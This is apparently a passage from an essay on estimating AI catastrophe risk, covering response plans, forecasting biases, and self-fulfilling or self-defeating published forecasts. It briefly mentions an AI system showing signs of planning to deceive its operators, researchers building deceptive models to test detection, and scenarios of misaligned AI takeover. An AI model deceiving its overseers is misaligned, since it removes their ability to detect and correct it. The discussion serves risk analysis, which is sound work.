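Greenblatt's levels run from more will to less, but *AI 2040* suggests that doing more may not always make the world safer. Kokotajlo prefers Plan A to the total shutdown of Plan S, mainly because he expects any shutdown to break down eventually and the race to resume. He told 80,000 Hours that he might switch to Plan S if he became convinced that shutdown agreements could last for decades. In the discussion under *AI 2040*, one of its authors also says that Plan S might be better than Plan A. The scenario's writers are therefore unsure which of the two strongest responses has the lower risk.

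A very long delay creates risks of its own. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, argues that waiting lowers the risk from AI but leaves more time for nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other disasters that safe AI could help prevent. He expects that within decades, not centuries, another year of delay would add more risk than it removes. A forecaster who counts only AI catastrophes would rate the longest delay as the safest.

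A response can also fail halfway. Under Plan A, the world keeps building data centres during the slowdown. The researcher Tom Davidson objects that if the agreement collapses, developers could race towards superintelligence with far more computing power than they have now. *AI 2040* has the countries destroy the new data centres if the deal breaks down, but they might be unwilling to wreck their own economies. Kokotajlo agrees the worry is reasonable and says he'd also be happy with a version that limits new data centres instead. He still expects a broken deal to leave the world no worse off than no deal, because researchers would have learned more in the meantime. Someone who disagreed could give "treaty signed, then abandoned" a higher risk than "no treaty", and would need a separate level for it in the formula.

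### What equal totals hide

The two researchers from the first section both published 16%, but their estimates of how much an adequate response would reduce the risk differ fourfold. One has a baseline of 40% and thinks an adequate response has a 75% chance of happening and would remove 32 percentage points of risk. The other has a baseline of 20% and thinks it has a 50% chance of happening and would remove only 8 points.

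The disagreement matters as soon as somebody has to decide what to do next. Further work could make an adequate response more likely, for example by persuading a government to act. It could also make the response more effective, or make the world less dangerous in case no adequate response arrives. The table shows how far each improvement would lower the 16%:

| Improvement | Baseline of 40% | Baseline of 20% |
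|---|---|---|
| An adequate response becomes 10 points more likely | 3.2 points | 0.8 points |
| Risk with an adequate response falls by 4 points | 3 points | 2 points |
| Risk without an adequate response falls by 4 points | 1 point | 2 points |

The researcher with the 40% baseline should care a great deal about persuading governments. Persuading them would lower the colleague's estimate by less than 1 percentage point, while either of the other improvements would lower it by 2. A grant-maker who knew only that both researchers said 16% couldn't choose between a campaign for regulation and a project to make unregulated AI systems safer.

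The headline figure can also mislead in the other direction. A third forecaster might put the risk at 60% without an adequate response and 28% with one, and give the response an even chance. This forecaster would publish 44% and sound far gloomier than the researcher who publishes 16% from a baseline of 40%. Yet both think an adequate response removes 32 percentage points of risk, so by either estimate, the same increase in its likelihood would reduce the risk equally. Raising q by a small amount lowers P by that amount times r0 − r1, so the benefit depends on that gap rather than on the size of P.

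A commenter on AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* puts the chance of extinction, or of losing any real control over the future, at 98% if the leading AI companies keep advancing in anything like the way they have so far. The commenter shares Kokotajlo's serious worry but thinks that regulating AI research while letting it continue would hardly lower the risk. Researchers might discover and publish a learning method so efficient that superhuman AI could run on modest hardware, which would make controls on giant data centres useless. The commenter wants penalties for spreading new knowledge about AI and, if possible, a ban on the research.

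Another participant pointed out that Plan A includes serious attempts to slow the discovery of better algorithms, and the commenter admitted to only skimming the scenario. An author added that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI is safe, but was open to stronger measures if there were political will. A closer reading might therefore resolve some of the disagreement. The rest is about how much Plan A would achieve, and the two sides might never have noticed it if they had compared only their fears about the present course.

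### What a change in the workforce would do

The gap between r0 and r1 shows how much difference an adequate response makes, but not how many people or how much money it would require. In 2022 Eli Lifland, who later co-wrote *AI 2040*, and Charlotte Siegmann tried to estimate the effect of the workforce directly. They considered an imaginary company that could, within a year, build transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. The company was fairly cautious and had between six months and two years to take special safety measures before anyone else was likely to deploy such a system.

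Lifland gave the company a 25% chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe caused by AI, and Siegmann gave it 56%. They then considered what would happen if half the people working on AI risk, weighted by talent, disappeared. They wanted to know the effect of doubling the effort, but they found it easier to imagine losing existing work than adding new work and expected the two answers to be correlated. Lifland estimated a relative change of 3%, with a range of 0.5–10%, and Siegmann 0.4%, with a range of 0.1–2%.

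Lifland and Siegmann measured these changes as percentages of the chance of survival, not of the risk, which makes them easy to misread. In their example, a rise in risk from 20% to 25% counts as 6.25%, since the chance of survival falls from 80% to 75%. Lifland's 3% is 3% of a 25% chance of survival, which takes the risk from 75% to 75.75%. Reading it as 3% of the risk would give 77.25% and overstate the effect threefold.

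The choice of measure also changes how they compare with Shah, who supposed that longtermists' work would halve the risk from 10% to 5%:

| | Shah | Lifland | Siegmann |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work taken away | All additional work by longtermists | Half the workforce | Half the workforce |
| Risk with the work | 5% | 75% | 44% |
| Risk without it | 10% | 75.75% | 44.2% |
| Share of the risk that the work removes | 50% | 1% | 0.5% |
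| Share of the chance of survival lost without it | 5.3% | 3% | 0.4% |

Measured by the share of risk removed, Shah thinks AI safety work is about fifty times as effective as Lifland does. On the measure Lifland and Siegmann use, Shah's figure is less than twice Lifland's, because halving a small risk and slightly reducing a large one can look similar when measured by the chance of survival. Percentage points matter most for a decision, and Shah estimates that the work lowers the risk by 5 points, Lifland by 0.75 and Siegmann by about 0.2.

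The three were also imagining different situations. Shah imagined losing all of a group's future work over a long and gradual development of AI. Lifland and Siegmann imagined losing half of a workforce when the leading company was at most a year away from transformative AI, which leaves little time for new people to learn the field or for slow research to produce results. Their estimates shouldn't be applied to a world where transformative AI is ten or twenty years away. Lifland raised his estimate while working on the problem because he came to think that a lot of alignment effort would be important in the last period before transformative AI. He still kept it low because he thought success depends largely on how hard alignment turns out to be, which nobody can change.

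Siegmann's calculation shows that a response can be valuable as a whole even if the last half of the workforce adds little. She estimated a 10–60% chance that AI would do what its operators intend without months of alignment work. If it wouldn't, she gave the company a 50–90% chance of avoiding catastrophe with advanced AI assistants and a 10% chance without them. She gave the assistants even odds of being available. Using 70%, the middle of her range with assistants, the company would avoid catastrophe in 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 10% = 40% of the futures where AI isn't aligned by default.

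Yet she estimated that losing half the people would reduce the chance of survival by only 0.4%. She commented that the number of people working on alignment was either far too low or far too high for the size of the problem, which may explain the small effect. If it is far too low, even doubling it won't be enough, and if it is far too high, half of them could do the job. A donor who saw only her estimate of what the whole response achieves would greatly overestimate what another researcher adds.

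## Do researchers misjudge the response they expect?

Lifland and Siegmann had to guess what half a workforce would achieve, and every all-things-considered estimate includes similar guesses. In the two-case formula, these are q, the chance of an adequate response, and r1, the risk that remains after one. A forecaster who sets q too low overestimates the risk of catastrophe, and one who sets q too high or r1 too low underestimates it.

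### Sleepwalk bias

Stefan Schubert (2016) argues in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* that people who predict disasters often underestimate how hard others will work to avert them. He calls this error *sleepwalk bias* because they assume that humanity will sleepwalk into the disaster. His examples include Marx's prediction that the ruling classes would fail to head off a bloody revolution, forecasts of environmental collapse and resource shortages, and the year 2000 computer problem. He thinks most of these could have ended in catastrophe if people hadn't acted with determination and ingenuity.

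Schubert suggests two causes. Extending a trend is easier than working out how people will interrupt it. People also confuse a *warning*, which gives the baseline risk if nobody acts, with a *prediction*, which gives the all-things-considered estimate the speaker would bet on. The researcher in the first section who published 16% could warn that the risk is 40% without an adequate response. If they offered that 40% as a prediction, they would overstate the risk by 24 percentage points.

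*The Problem*, from Yudkowsky's institute MIRI, gives a warning of this kind. It describes human extinction as the default outcome if governments don't step in to halt AI development. People can easily drop the condition when they repeat the claim. One commenter under Schubert's post thought this had happened to Thomas Malthus. Malthus said the world would run out of food if population grew without limit, but people remember him for a failed prediction of famine.

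Schubert also sees why a forecaster might prefer to predict what will happen all things considered, including how people will respond. A high probability of this kind is harder to dismiss than a warning about what happens if nobody acts, because everybody knows that people will take some action.

### Disasters that people failed to avert

Another commenter replied with examples of disasters that people had time to prevent but didn't. The crisis that led to the First World War lasted more than a month, but diplomats failed to prevent the war. Germany invaded the Soviet Union although many of its generals had resolved never to fight on two fronts again. The *Titanic* took over two and a half hours to sink, yet many lifeboats left with empty seats.

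Schubert asked whether these were only cases of sleepwalking, or whether observers at the time had also wrongly predicted that people would act. He claims only that people expect sleepwalking more often than it occurs. A list of disasters can't refute that, and his own list of averted disasters can't establish it. A third commenter said that a test would need a representative sample of predictions and warnings. Another doubted that many of the averted disasters were ever going to happen, which would mean that the forecasters had misjudged the danger rather than the response.

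Schubert calls the bias a "pro tanto" reason to worry less, meaning one that other reasons may outweigh. He accepts that people could be too optimistic about existential risk overall. He also says people who study these risks may have overcome the bias or even overcorrected for it.

After reading the comments he added a list of conditions that make sleepwalking more likely:

- The disaster arrives too fast for people to react.
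- It is unclear whether it will happen at all.
- More immediate concerns crowd it out, especially for voters.
- Conflict or free-riding gets in the way of cooperation.
- The problem is technically harder than people first thought.

AI could meet all five. Ord expects the evidence of danger to stay ambiguous, companies and countries are racing each other, and Shah estimates a much higher risk if progress is sudden. Schubert's general argument is therefore less reassuring about AI than about the year 2000 problem, whose date everybody knew in advance. He also suspects that people don't distinguish enough between situations where sleepwalking is plausible and those where it isn't. If he is right, a forecaster could be too pessimistic about most disasters and still too optimistic about AI.

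### Did AI researchers expect too little of governments?

In *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*, Matthew Barnett (2023) found something like sleepwalk bias, which he calls "the assumption of an inattentive humanity", in stories about AI disaster. In one such story, by the safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn, somebody uses AI to make a virus that kills about 1,000 people, and the public forgets the story's AI incidents as quickly as an oil spill. Schubert objected that people understand oil spills and don't expect one to lead to many more. He expected a much stronger reaction to harm from a poorly understood technology that gets more powerful every year. An article in Gizmodo makes a similar complaint about dystopian forecasts in general, and calls a scenario in which nobody tries to resolve the crisis "probably bad futurism".

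Barnett thought the events of 2023 supported Schubert. President Biden had issued an executive order on AI safety, Congress had held a hearing on AI risk and Britain had hosted a safety summit, all while AI was still relatively harmless. Barnett expected more to follow, and gave a 60–90% chance that the United States would adopt AI regulations before 2035 with sensible requirements for uncovering deception in the most powerful models, for example by testing them in simulations or examining their internal workings.

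This is one of the few forecasts about the response that people will be able to check. Part of the evidence for it weakened when President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but the forecast period doesn't end for years.

Barnett was mainly optimistic that governments would act, and worried more about whether they would act well. He pointed to the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which made it illegal to bypass copy protection even when the copying infringed no copyright. Some people argue that it discouraged research on cryptography and left computers less secure. Similarly, AI regulation could be strict and still do little to prevent extinction. A forecaster who rightly expects governments to act can therefore still set q too high by counting any large response as adequate.

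### Researchers' optimism about their own work

Researchers tend to expect too much when they forecast their own projects. In *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials*, Benjamin, Hey and colleagues (2022) asked the scientists in charge of newly registered medical trials how likely their trial was to reach each of three goals, then checked the outcomes.

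| Goal | Average forecast | Trials that reached it | Trials checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistically significant result in favour of the treatment | 59.6% | 43.3% | 104 |
| As many patients as planned | 78.8% | 42.7% | 281 |
| Finished by the planned date | 72.2% | 13.4% | 536 |

Someone who answered 50% every time would have scored as well as the scientists on the treatment's success and much better on the other two goals. The scientists still had some ability to tell which treatments would succeed. Only 16.7% of those invited took part, so their answers may not be representative.

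The last row shows the *planning fallacy*, the tendency to believe that one's own project will go to plan while knowing that most similar projects have run late. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students when they would hand in their theses. The students expected to take 33.9 days on average and took 55.5, not counting four who still hadn't finished two semesters later. Fewer than half met even the date they had predicted if everything went as badly as it possibly could.

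*Cognitive biases contributing to AI x-risk* points out that many experiments on cognitive biases have failed to replicate. The planning fallacy has held up better, and *Backward planning* cites studies that found it in a wide range of personal, academic and work tasks.

Delay matters more for AI safety than for most research, because a method that arrives after the first dangerous system may be useless. If a safety project overran by the same proportion as the theses, a five-year plan would take just over eight years. A forecaster who expected superintelligence in seven years would have wrongly counted on having the result by then.

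Overestimating each project's chance of success doesn't necessarily mean overestimating the whole field's chance by the same amount. Suppose three independent projects each have a 43% chance of success, as in the trials, but their leaders believe it is 60%. If the field needs all three to succeed, the true chance is about 8% and the leaders would say 21%. If any one is enough, the true chance is about 82% and they would say 93%. The error is 12 or 13 percentage points in both cases. With ten projects, any one of which would be enough, the error would almost disappear because at least one would very probably succeed.

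The bias also seems to depend on whose work people are forecasting. In another experiment by Buehler and colleagues, observers who predicted when somebody else would finish a task overestimated the time. Safety researchers forecast alignment research as insiders but government action as outsiders, so the same person could expect too much of their colleagues and too little of politicians, committing both the planning fallacy and sleepwalk bias in a single estimate.

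### Who joins the field and who leaves

People choose their careers partly based on what they already believe. Someone who thinks AI is harmless, or that it will kill everyone whatever researchers do, has little reason to work on AI safety. The field should therefore attract people who think the danger is large and the problem is tractable, which means a high r0 and a low r1.

Some researchers also leave technical alignment when they lose hope in it. MIRI (2025) reports that it focused mainly on technical research until about 2022 and has since turned to warning about the race to superintelligence. Its staff still work to reduce the risk, but a survey of technical alignment researchers today would miss those who gave up on that work, and those who remain will tend to be more hopeful about it.

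Safety researchers' jobs and status also depend on other people taking the danger seriously, which could encourage high estimates of r0. This incentive is probably weaker than it looks, because people who want money or status have easier ways to get them, and staff who build AI have an incentive to play the danger down.

Selection for a high r0 raises the published estimate and selection for a low r1 lowers it, so the two can cancel out. Suppose the true risk is 30% without an adequate response (r0) and 14% with one (r1), and the chance of an adequate response is 50%. The total risk is 22%. A researcher who believed the risks were 40% and 4% would also publish 22%. That estimate would be right, but the researcher would think an adequate response removes 36 percentage points of risk when it removes 16. Checking the published estimate would not reveal this mistake, and a donor who relied on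 the researcher's reasoning would think that making an adequate response more likely is more than twice as valuable as it is.

### Which error fits a moderate estimate

The researcher who publishes a 16% risk of catastrophe, based on a 75% chance of an adequate response, already assumes that people will probably act. If an adequate response were certain, the risk would still be 8%, so underestimating the response (sleepwalk bias) can't have added more than 8 percentage points. Without an adequate response, the risk would be 40%, 24 points higher than the published figure.

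A pessimist who agrees about both risks but gives the response only a 10% chance has an all-things-considered estimate of about 37%. Sleepwalk bias could make that estimate up to 29 points too high, while too much faith in the response could make it only about 3 points too low. For the colleague who publishes 16% from a baseline of 20%, misjudging the chance of the response could shift the estimate by at most 4 points in either direction.

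This suggests that excessive optimism is the more serious worry for researchers whose moderate figures depend on the field's success. Ord's figures, for instance, explicitly allow for a substantial response, so it makes little sense to accuse him of ignoring it. The clinical trials also give some reason to think people expect too much of research they are close to. But the political reaction of 2023 was stronger than many safety researchers had assumed, so some of them may have set q too low. Neither kind of evidence is strong enough to show how far off a typical estimate is, or even in which direction.

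Better evidence would require dated forecasts by safety researchers about their own projects, such as whether a method will work and by when, and about what companies and governments will do by a given year. Somebody would then have to check both sets of forecasts against what happened. There seems to be no such record for AI safety. Even in medicine, where thousands of trials are on public registers, Benjamin and colleagues knew of only two earlier studies that had directly tested investigators' judgments. AI safety researchers' forecasts would be harder to check, because people disagree about what counts as success in alignment.

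### How much ordinary effort achieves

Even if researchers could accurately forecast how much people will do in response to AI, they would still disagree about what it would achieve. The response will probably be patchy, late and badly coordinated, as most responses are. Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, have opposite views on whether that could be enough.

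On April Fools' Day 2022, Yudkowsky published an essay proposing that since humanity was almost certain to die, it should try to die with more dignity. The title was a joke, but the argument was serious. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a reply, summarises his reasons as the extreme difficulty of alignment and the lack of any strategy that could plausibly work. The reply's author found the framing demotivating.

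Yudkowsky gives the example of a researcher who detects signs that an AI system may be planning to deceive its operators. The managers ask what to do, but nobody knows how to build a system that wouldn't. Since the evidence isn't conclusive and competitors are close behind, the managers carry on. If the most careful companies did stop, he expected a less careful one to destroy the world about a year later. He also denies that people become much more reasonable once they are frightened, whereas Schubert expects nearly the opposite.

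He measures dignity by the logarithm of humanity's odds of survival, so anything that doubles the odds is worth the same amount. Its effect on the probability of survival depends on where humanity starts:

| Chance of survival | After the odds double | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1 points |
| 10% | 18.2% | 8.2 points |
| 50% | 66.7% | 16.7 points |
| 90% | 94.7% | 4.7 points |

Yudkowsky thinks humanity is near the top row, where even excellent work hardly changes the probability. Karnofsky (2023), in *Success without dignity*, places it further down. He gives humanity a better than 10% chance of avoiding AI takeover even if the groups focused on misaligned AI hardly grow in size or influence and have no highly surprising insights. This conditional estimate has a clear baseline, but it is modest, since it is compatible with a takeover risk of almost 90%. He says he doesn't mean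 it to make anyone relax, and he thinks every bit of improvement helps.

In Karnofsky's hopeful story, the first AI systems with roughly human abilities might turn out to be easy to align. Companies have commercial reasons, including the fear of lawsuits, to train these systems carefully and search for bad behaviour, and they could use some systems to look for faults in others. Aligned systems could then greatly outnumber misaligned ones and take over much of the safety work. They might find a cheap method that also works for more capable AI, or demonstrate the danger so convincingly that governments impose strict controls.

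He considers three objections. AI might become far more capable too quickly for the first stage to help, even human-level systems might naturally develop dangerous goals, or a few misaligned systems might do catastrophic damage despite being outnumbered. He thinks each is less than 50% likely. If they were independent and each just under 50% likely, there would be at least a one in eight chance that none held. This fits his "better than 10%", though a good outcome would also need other things to go well.

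Karnofsky argues that most successful human projects look like "dumpster fires" up close. He cites the eradication of smallpox and the absence of any nuclear detonation since 1945 other than tests. He says a bed net with holes can still prevent malaria. But people fighting smallpox could fail in one place and try again, while Yudkowsky expects no second attempt with superintelligence. He compares alignment to building rockets, where a designer's misunderstanding usually makes the rocket explode and rarely makes it fly better than planned. So they disagree mostly about how many mistakes people can make and still succeed. Someone who accepted Yudkowsky's view could put the risk near 100% even while expecting people to try hard.

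### Two mistakes that readers make

Readers who know about sleepwalk bias may lower every alarming estimate. This is reasonable for a baseline, but an all-things-considered estimate already includes the expected response, so lowering it counts the response twice. The researcher with the 40% baseline expects the response to remove three fifths of the risk, and so publishes 16%. A reader who takes 16% as the risk if nobody acts, and removes three fifths again, ends up with 6.4%. Similarly, Ord had already halved his estimate from one in three to one in six, so a reader who mistook one in six for a baseline and halved it again would get one in twelve. Readers can avoid this error by finding out what the forecaster assumed before they adjust the estimate.

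Other readers understand that the estimate includes a response and conclude that they don't need to contribute to it. Suppose ten donors fund the work behind the 75% chance of an adequate response, and each donor's money accounts for 5 percentage points of it. If one stops giving, the risk rises from 16% to 17.6%, which may seem tolerable. If all ten stop for this reason, the chance of an adequate response falls to 25% and the risk doubles to 32%. Schubert makes this point briefly, saying that if pessimistic predictions can defeat themselves, "so may optimistic predictions".

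Stepping back isn't always a mistake. *You're allowed to care about things besides AI safety* argues that people should feel free to do so, and notes that AI companies, experts and policymakers are now aware of the problem and many care a lot about it. A person can safely leave if others would do the work anyway. Barnett recommends a more limited version, in which safety researchers move to problems that governments and companies are unlikely to solve on their own, such as gradual, long-term drift in AI systems' values.

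But it can be hard to tell what others would do without the researchers' own work. Barnett expects regulators to tighten the rules on deception as they see more evidence that the problem is hard, partly from researchers who deliberately build deceptive models and show how hard they are to catch. Safety researchers do much of that work. If they stopped because they expected regulation, regulators would have less evidence to act on, and the regulation might come later or not at all.

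## When the published figure changes the response

Publishing a catastrophe estimate can make it wrong by changing how people respond to the risk. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) recounts how the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that the same effect made economic forecasting impossible. He thought any forecast with enough authority and reach would change economic activity and so invalidate itself.

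Whether a catastrophe estimate has the same problem depends on the *response function*, which gives the realized risk r(p) for each figure p that a forecaster might publish. The forecaster needs a figure for which r(p) = p. Such a forecast is *self-consistent*, meaning it is still correct after people have reacted to it.

Take the researcher from the first section, who put the risk at 40% without an adequate response and 8% with one. In that example, governments and companies had a 75% chance of responding adequately whether or not they saw the estimate. Suppose instead that they act only if a published figure alarms them. The chance of an adequate response rises in proportion to the figure, and reaches 75% when the researcher publishes 40%. This gives

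r(p) = 0.40 − 0.6p

for figures up to 50%. Higher figures have no extra effect, so the risk never falls below 10%.

If the researcher publishes nothing, the risk is 40%, so a private estimate of 40% is correct. Publishing 40% cuts the risk to 16%. If the researcher publishes 16% instead, readers are less alarmed, the chance of an adequate response is only 30%, and the risk is about 30%. Publishing 10% leaves the risk at 34%. The self-consistent figure is the one that equals the risk after it is published. It solves p = 0.40 − 0.6p, so p = 0.40 / 1.6 = 25%.

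### The 1954 results

Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), and Herbert Simon, in a paper of the same year, showed that Morgenstern had been too pessimistic. Grunberg and Modigliani studied commodity prices. If a forecaster predicts a high price, suppliers may produce more and push the price down. Simon studied election forecasts, which can create a "bandwagon" effect, when voters side with the leading candidate, or an "underdog" effect, when they side with the one who is behind. In both cases, a correct public forecast exists if the outcome changes continuously with the forecast, without sudden jumps, and stays within fixed limits.

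For a single probability, a graph is enough to prove that a self-consistent figure exists. The horizontal axis shows the published figure and the vertical axis shows the realized risk, both from 0% to 100%, and the diagonal marks where the two are equal. The response curve can't start below the diagonal, because no risk is less than 0%, and it can't end above it, because no risk is more than 100%. A curve without jumps must therefore meet the diagonal somewhere, and the figure at that point is self-consistent.

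If publishing a higher figure always lowers the risk, only one figure can still be accurate after people respond to it. If a forecast can be self-fulfilling, there can be several. In Merton's story of the solvent bank, a forecaster who published a 5% chance of collapse might keep depositors calm, while one who published a 90% chance might start a run. Both could be right, so a forecaster can't choose between the two figures on accuracy alone.

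The proof also doesn't show how to find the figure. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) points out that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster must know the whole response function, including how far people will believe the forecast. Suppose people react to the researcher's figure only half as strongly as in the example, so that r(p) = 0.40 − 0.3p. The self-consistent figure is then about 31%. If the researcher expected the full reaction and published 25%, the actual risk would be 32.5%.

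Palacio-Vera's model includes "hermits", who contribute to a common cause when they expect others not to, and "trackers", who contribute when they expect others to do so. A low catastrophe estimate that assumes a strong response could discourage hermits from contributing and encourage trackers to contribute. If the group has enough hermits, a correct public forecast is possible even when the forecaster doesn't know how far people believe it, because they correct their expectations after each mistake. That helps with recurring problems such as traffic jams, but much less with a catastrophe that can happen only once.

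Other economists have questioned how often the 1954 results apply. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster relies on a very narrow class of data. According to *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023), some authors think continuous response functions are so unlike real social behaviour that the 1954 results rarely apply.

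### Correcting the forecast step by step

A forecaster who doesn't know the response function might publish a figure, see how people react, and replace it with the new risk. In the first example this works. The published figures are 40, 16, 30, 22, 27 and 24%, and later ones settle at 25%. Each revision leaves an error 0.6 times as large as the last, in the opposite direction.

It fails if people react more strongly. Suppose the risk is 60% when nobody is alarmed and

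r(p) = 0.6 − 1.5p

with a risk of zero for any figure above 40%. The self-consistent figure is 24%. A forecaster who starts very close to it, at 25%, will publish 22.5, 26, 21, 29, 16, 35 and then 7%, because each error is one and a half times the last. Eventually the figures alternate between 0% and 60%. A correct forecast exists, but the forecaster keeps overshooting it. Moving only halfway towards the new risk each time would solve the problem in this example, since the error would then shrink to a quarter of its size at every step.

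Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) studied the same process in machine learning, in an earlier paper also called *Performative Prediction*. Developers often retrain a model on new data when its predictions become less accurate, but those predictions may have changed the data. The paper gives conditions under which repeated retraining converges on a stable model. For a single probability graded by its squared error, the conditions hold if a one-point change in the published figure moves the realized risk by less than one point. The first example meets this requirement, but the second doesn't.

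These corrections assume the forecaster can observe the realized risk. A bank can count how many of its borrowers default, but nobody can measure the probability of a future AI catastrophe. The researcher would have to infer it from signs such as new laws and safety budgets. The examples also assume that the response depends only on the latest figure, but a treaty that governments signed after reading 40% would probably stay in force when the figure fell to 16%, so the risk wouldn't rise all the way back to 30%.

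### A government that acts only above a threshold

Suppose the risk is 30% unless a government acts and 5% if it does, and the government acts only on a published figure of 20% or more. Any figure of 20% or more then leads to a risk of 5%, and any lower figure leads to 30%. No published figure matches the risk that results from it, because the response curve drops from 30% to 5% without crossing the line where the two are equal.

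Such thresholds are common. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) mentions school counsellors who give extra attention to students whose predicted probabilities fall below a fixed cut-off.

Uncertainty about the threshold can make a self-consistent forecast possible again. If the researcher thinks the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 10% and 30%, then within that range

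r(p) = 0.30 − 0.25 × (p − 0.10) / 0.20

and the self-consistent figure is about 19%. At that figure the government has a 44% chance of acting. But if the government has already settled on 20%, an official who knows this can see that 19% will produce no action and leave a risk of 30%. The forecast is self-consistent only given what the researcher knows. A smooth response is more realistic when many governments, companies and donors each have their own threshold, because a slightly higher figure then persuades a few more of them.

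Perdomo describes another solution, choosing the figure at random. In the example, the forecaster could publish 20% with a probability of 40%, and a figure just below 20% otherwise. The average risk would be 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 30% = 20%, which matches the average forecast. Over thousands of students, this could make predictions accurate on average. It helps little with a single catastrophe, because the public sees only one figure and either one would be wrong.

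### Stable predictions and predictions that perform best

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call a prediction "performative" if it influences the outcome it predicts. In their example, a bank expects a borrower to default and so charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. A prediction is *stable* if no other prediction would have scored better on the outcomes that followed its publication. It is *optimal* if it scores best when every prediction is scored on the outcomes that it would cause. For a single probability, the stable prediction is the self-consistent one.

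The paper illustrates the difference with a biased coin. As a numerical example, suppose the coin has a 70% chance of landing heads after a forecast of 50%, and each extra point in the forecast adds a quarter of a point to that chance. The stable forecast is about 77%. But a forecaster who wants the smallest expected squared error should publish 90%, although this raises the chance of heads to only 80%. The exaggerated forecast is further from the actual chance, but it makes the coin more predictable, which reduces the expected error by more than the exaggeration adds.

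The same thing happens in the first catastrophe example, where publishing 25% leaves the risk at 25%, but publishing about 32% lowers the risk to 21% and gets the best score. Ordinary scoring can therefore favour a figure that doesn't match the risk that results from publishing it, as *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* notes.

*Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that a stable prediction can perform arbitrarily worse than the optimal one. In an extreme example from Perdomo, publishing a forecast sets the event's probability one point above the forecast if it is 50% or less, and one point below it otherwise. Choosing at random between 50% and a figure just above it gives a forecast that is correct on average but predicts the outcome no better than a coin toss. Forecasts of 0% and 100% both predict the outcome almost perfectly. If the event were an existential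 catastrophe, the 100% forecast would score as well as the 0% forecast while making the disaster nearly certain.

### Publishing an inflated figure

A forecaster who wants to prevent the catastrophe has a different aim from one who only wants to be accurate. In the first example, publishing 50% leads to the lowest realized risk. But that figure is false on any reading, because it is higher than both the 10% risk that remains after people react and the 40% risk they would have faced if nobody had acted.

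The argument for publishing the inaccurate figure anyway is that, in the hypothetical example, publishing the accurate one, 25%, leaves the risk of human extinction 15 percentage points higher. Forecasters in other fields also want to change outcomes. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) distinguishes the need for accuracy from the desire to influence what happens, and gives the example of predicting a medical condition in order to prevent it.

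Accuracy can also be harmful when people have to act together. In *Performative Prediction on Games and Mechanism Design*, Góis, Mofakhami and colleagues (2024) modelled a group facing a shared risk, whose members decide whether to trust a forecast based on its past accuracy. They found that searching for stable, accurate predictions could, with high probability, lead to the worst outcome for the group. A forecaster who knew how the members behaved could find better compromises between accuracy and the group's welfare.

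Climate scientists face a version of this choice. According to *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating*, they worry that forecasts that account for society's response will calm the fears that motivate that response. It argues that this worry helps explain why scientists often sound more alarming in the popular media than in their papers.

The simplest objection to publishing an inflated figure is that it is a lie to people who asked what the expert believes. Forecasters interviewed for *Good intentions, unintended consequences* (2024) said that they generally aim to be as accurate as possible. The paper compares knowingly publishing a harmful false forecast to shouting "fire" in a crowded theatre. The comparison is about people with bad motives, such as someone who forecasts a high share price before selling, and a researcher trying to prevent extinction has a better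 motive. But readers can't see a forecaster's motives, and they use the figure for more than one purpose. A government that believed a figure of 50% might take money from pandemic preparedness, or choose a riskier plan for AI out of desperation.

The forecaster also has to know how others will respond to an inflated figure before expecting the lie to help. If alarm makes countries race each other or people give up, the lie could raise the risk.

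Even if alarm reduces the risk, exaggeration may stop working once readers expect it. Suppose readers learn that safety researchers double their estimates, and start halving every published figure. They now treat a published 50% as 25%, and the realized risk is 25%, the same as if researchers had published an honest 25% and readers had trusted it. The exaggeration also damages the credibility of honest researchers. If one of them publishes 25%, readers treat it as 12.5%, and the risk is 32.5%.

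Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu (2023) observe in *Forecasting with Feedback* that some decision makers try to "invert" a forecast to recover what the forecaster knows. A reader who knew the response function in the first example could work out that a self-consistent 25% implies a 40% risk if nobody acts. That reader might then respond to the 40% instead, which would change the response function, and 25% would no longer be self-consistent.

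Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu also give a reason not to assume that a biased forecaster is lying. In their model, the forecaster doesn't know exactly how strongly the decision maker will react, and a more extreme forecast provokes a reaction that is harder to predict. So the forecaster can reduce the expected error by publishing a less extreme figure than the unbiased one. They think this could help explain why the Federal Reserve staff's inflation forecasts were too high for long periods and too low for others.

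A researcher can honestly get much of the benefit of alarm by saying that the risk is 40% if nobody responds, which stays true however people react. If readers take this as seriously as they would an unconditional 40%, the realized risk falls to 16%, only 6 points above the risk under the lie. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* recommends conditional estimates for this reason. Readers may take a conditional warning less seriously, or drop the condition when they repeat it. Even so, the lie would have to work much better than the warning to justify the harm it does, and nobody knows the response function well enough to show that it would.

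### One researcher and the whole field

Most predictions have little influence on what they predict. The same post points out that Liverpool's forward Mohamed Salah keeps trying to score even when forecasters expect his team to win, because he knows that their forecast already accounts for his goals.

Suppose policymakers respond to the average of 59 estimates, the number in the February 2026 survey of AI safety leaders, and the risk depends on that average as in the first example. If everyone says 25% and one respondent switches to 50%, the average rises by about 0.4 points and the risk falls by about a quarter of a point. If all 59 switch, the risk falls by 15 points. A quarter of a point matters when the outcome is extinction, but an ordinary researcher's effect on the risk is tiny compared with the uncertainty in the estimate itself, which Ord put at a factor of three for his own figures.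 Someone as prominent as Hinton or Amodei could have a much larger effect.

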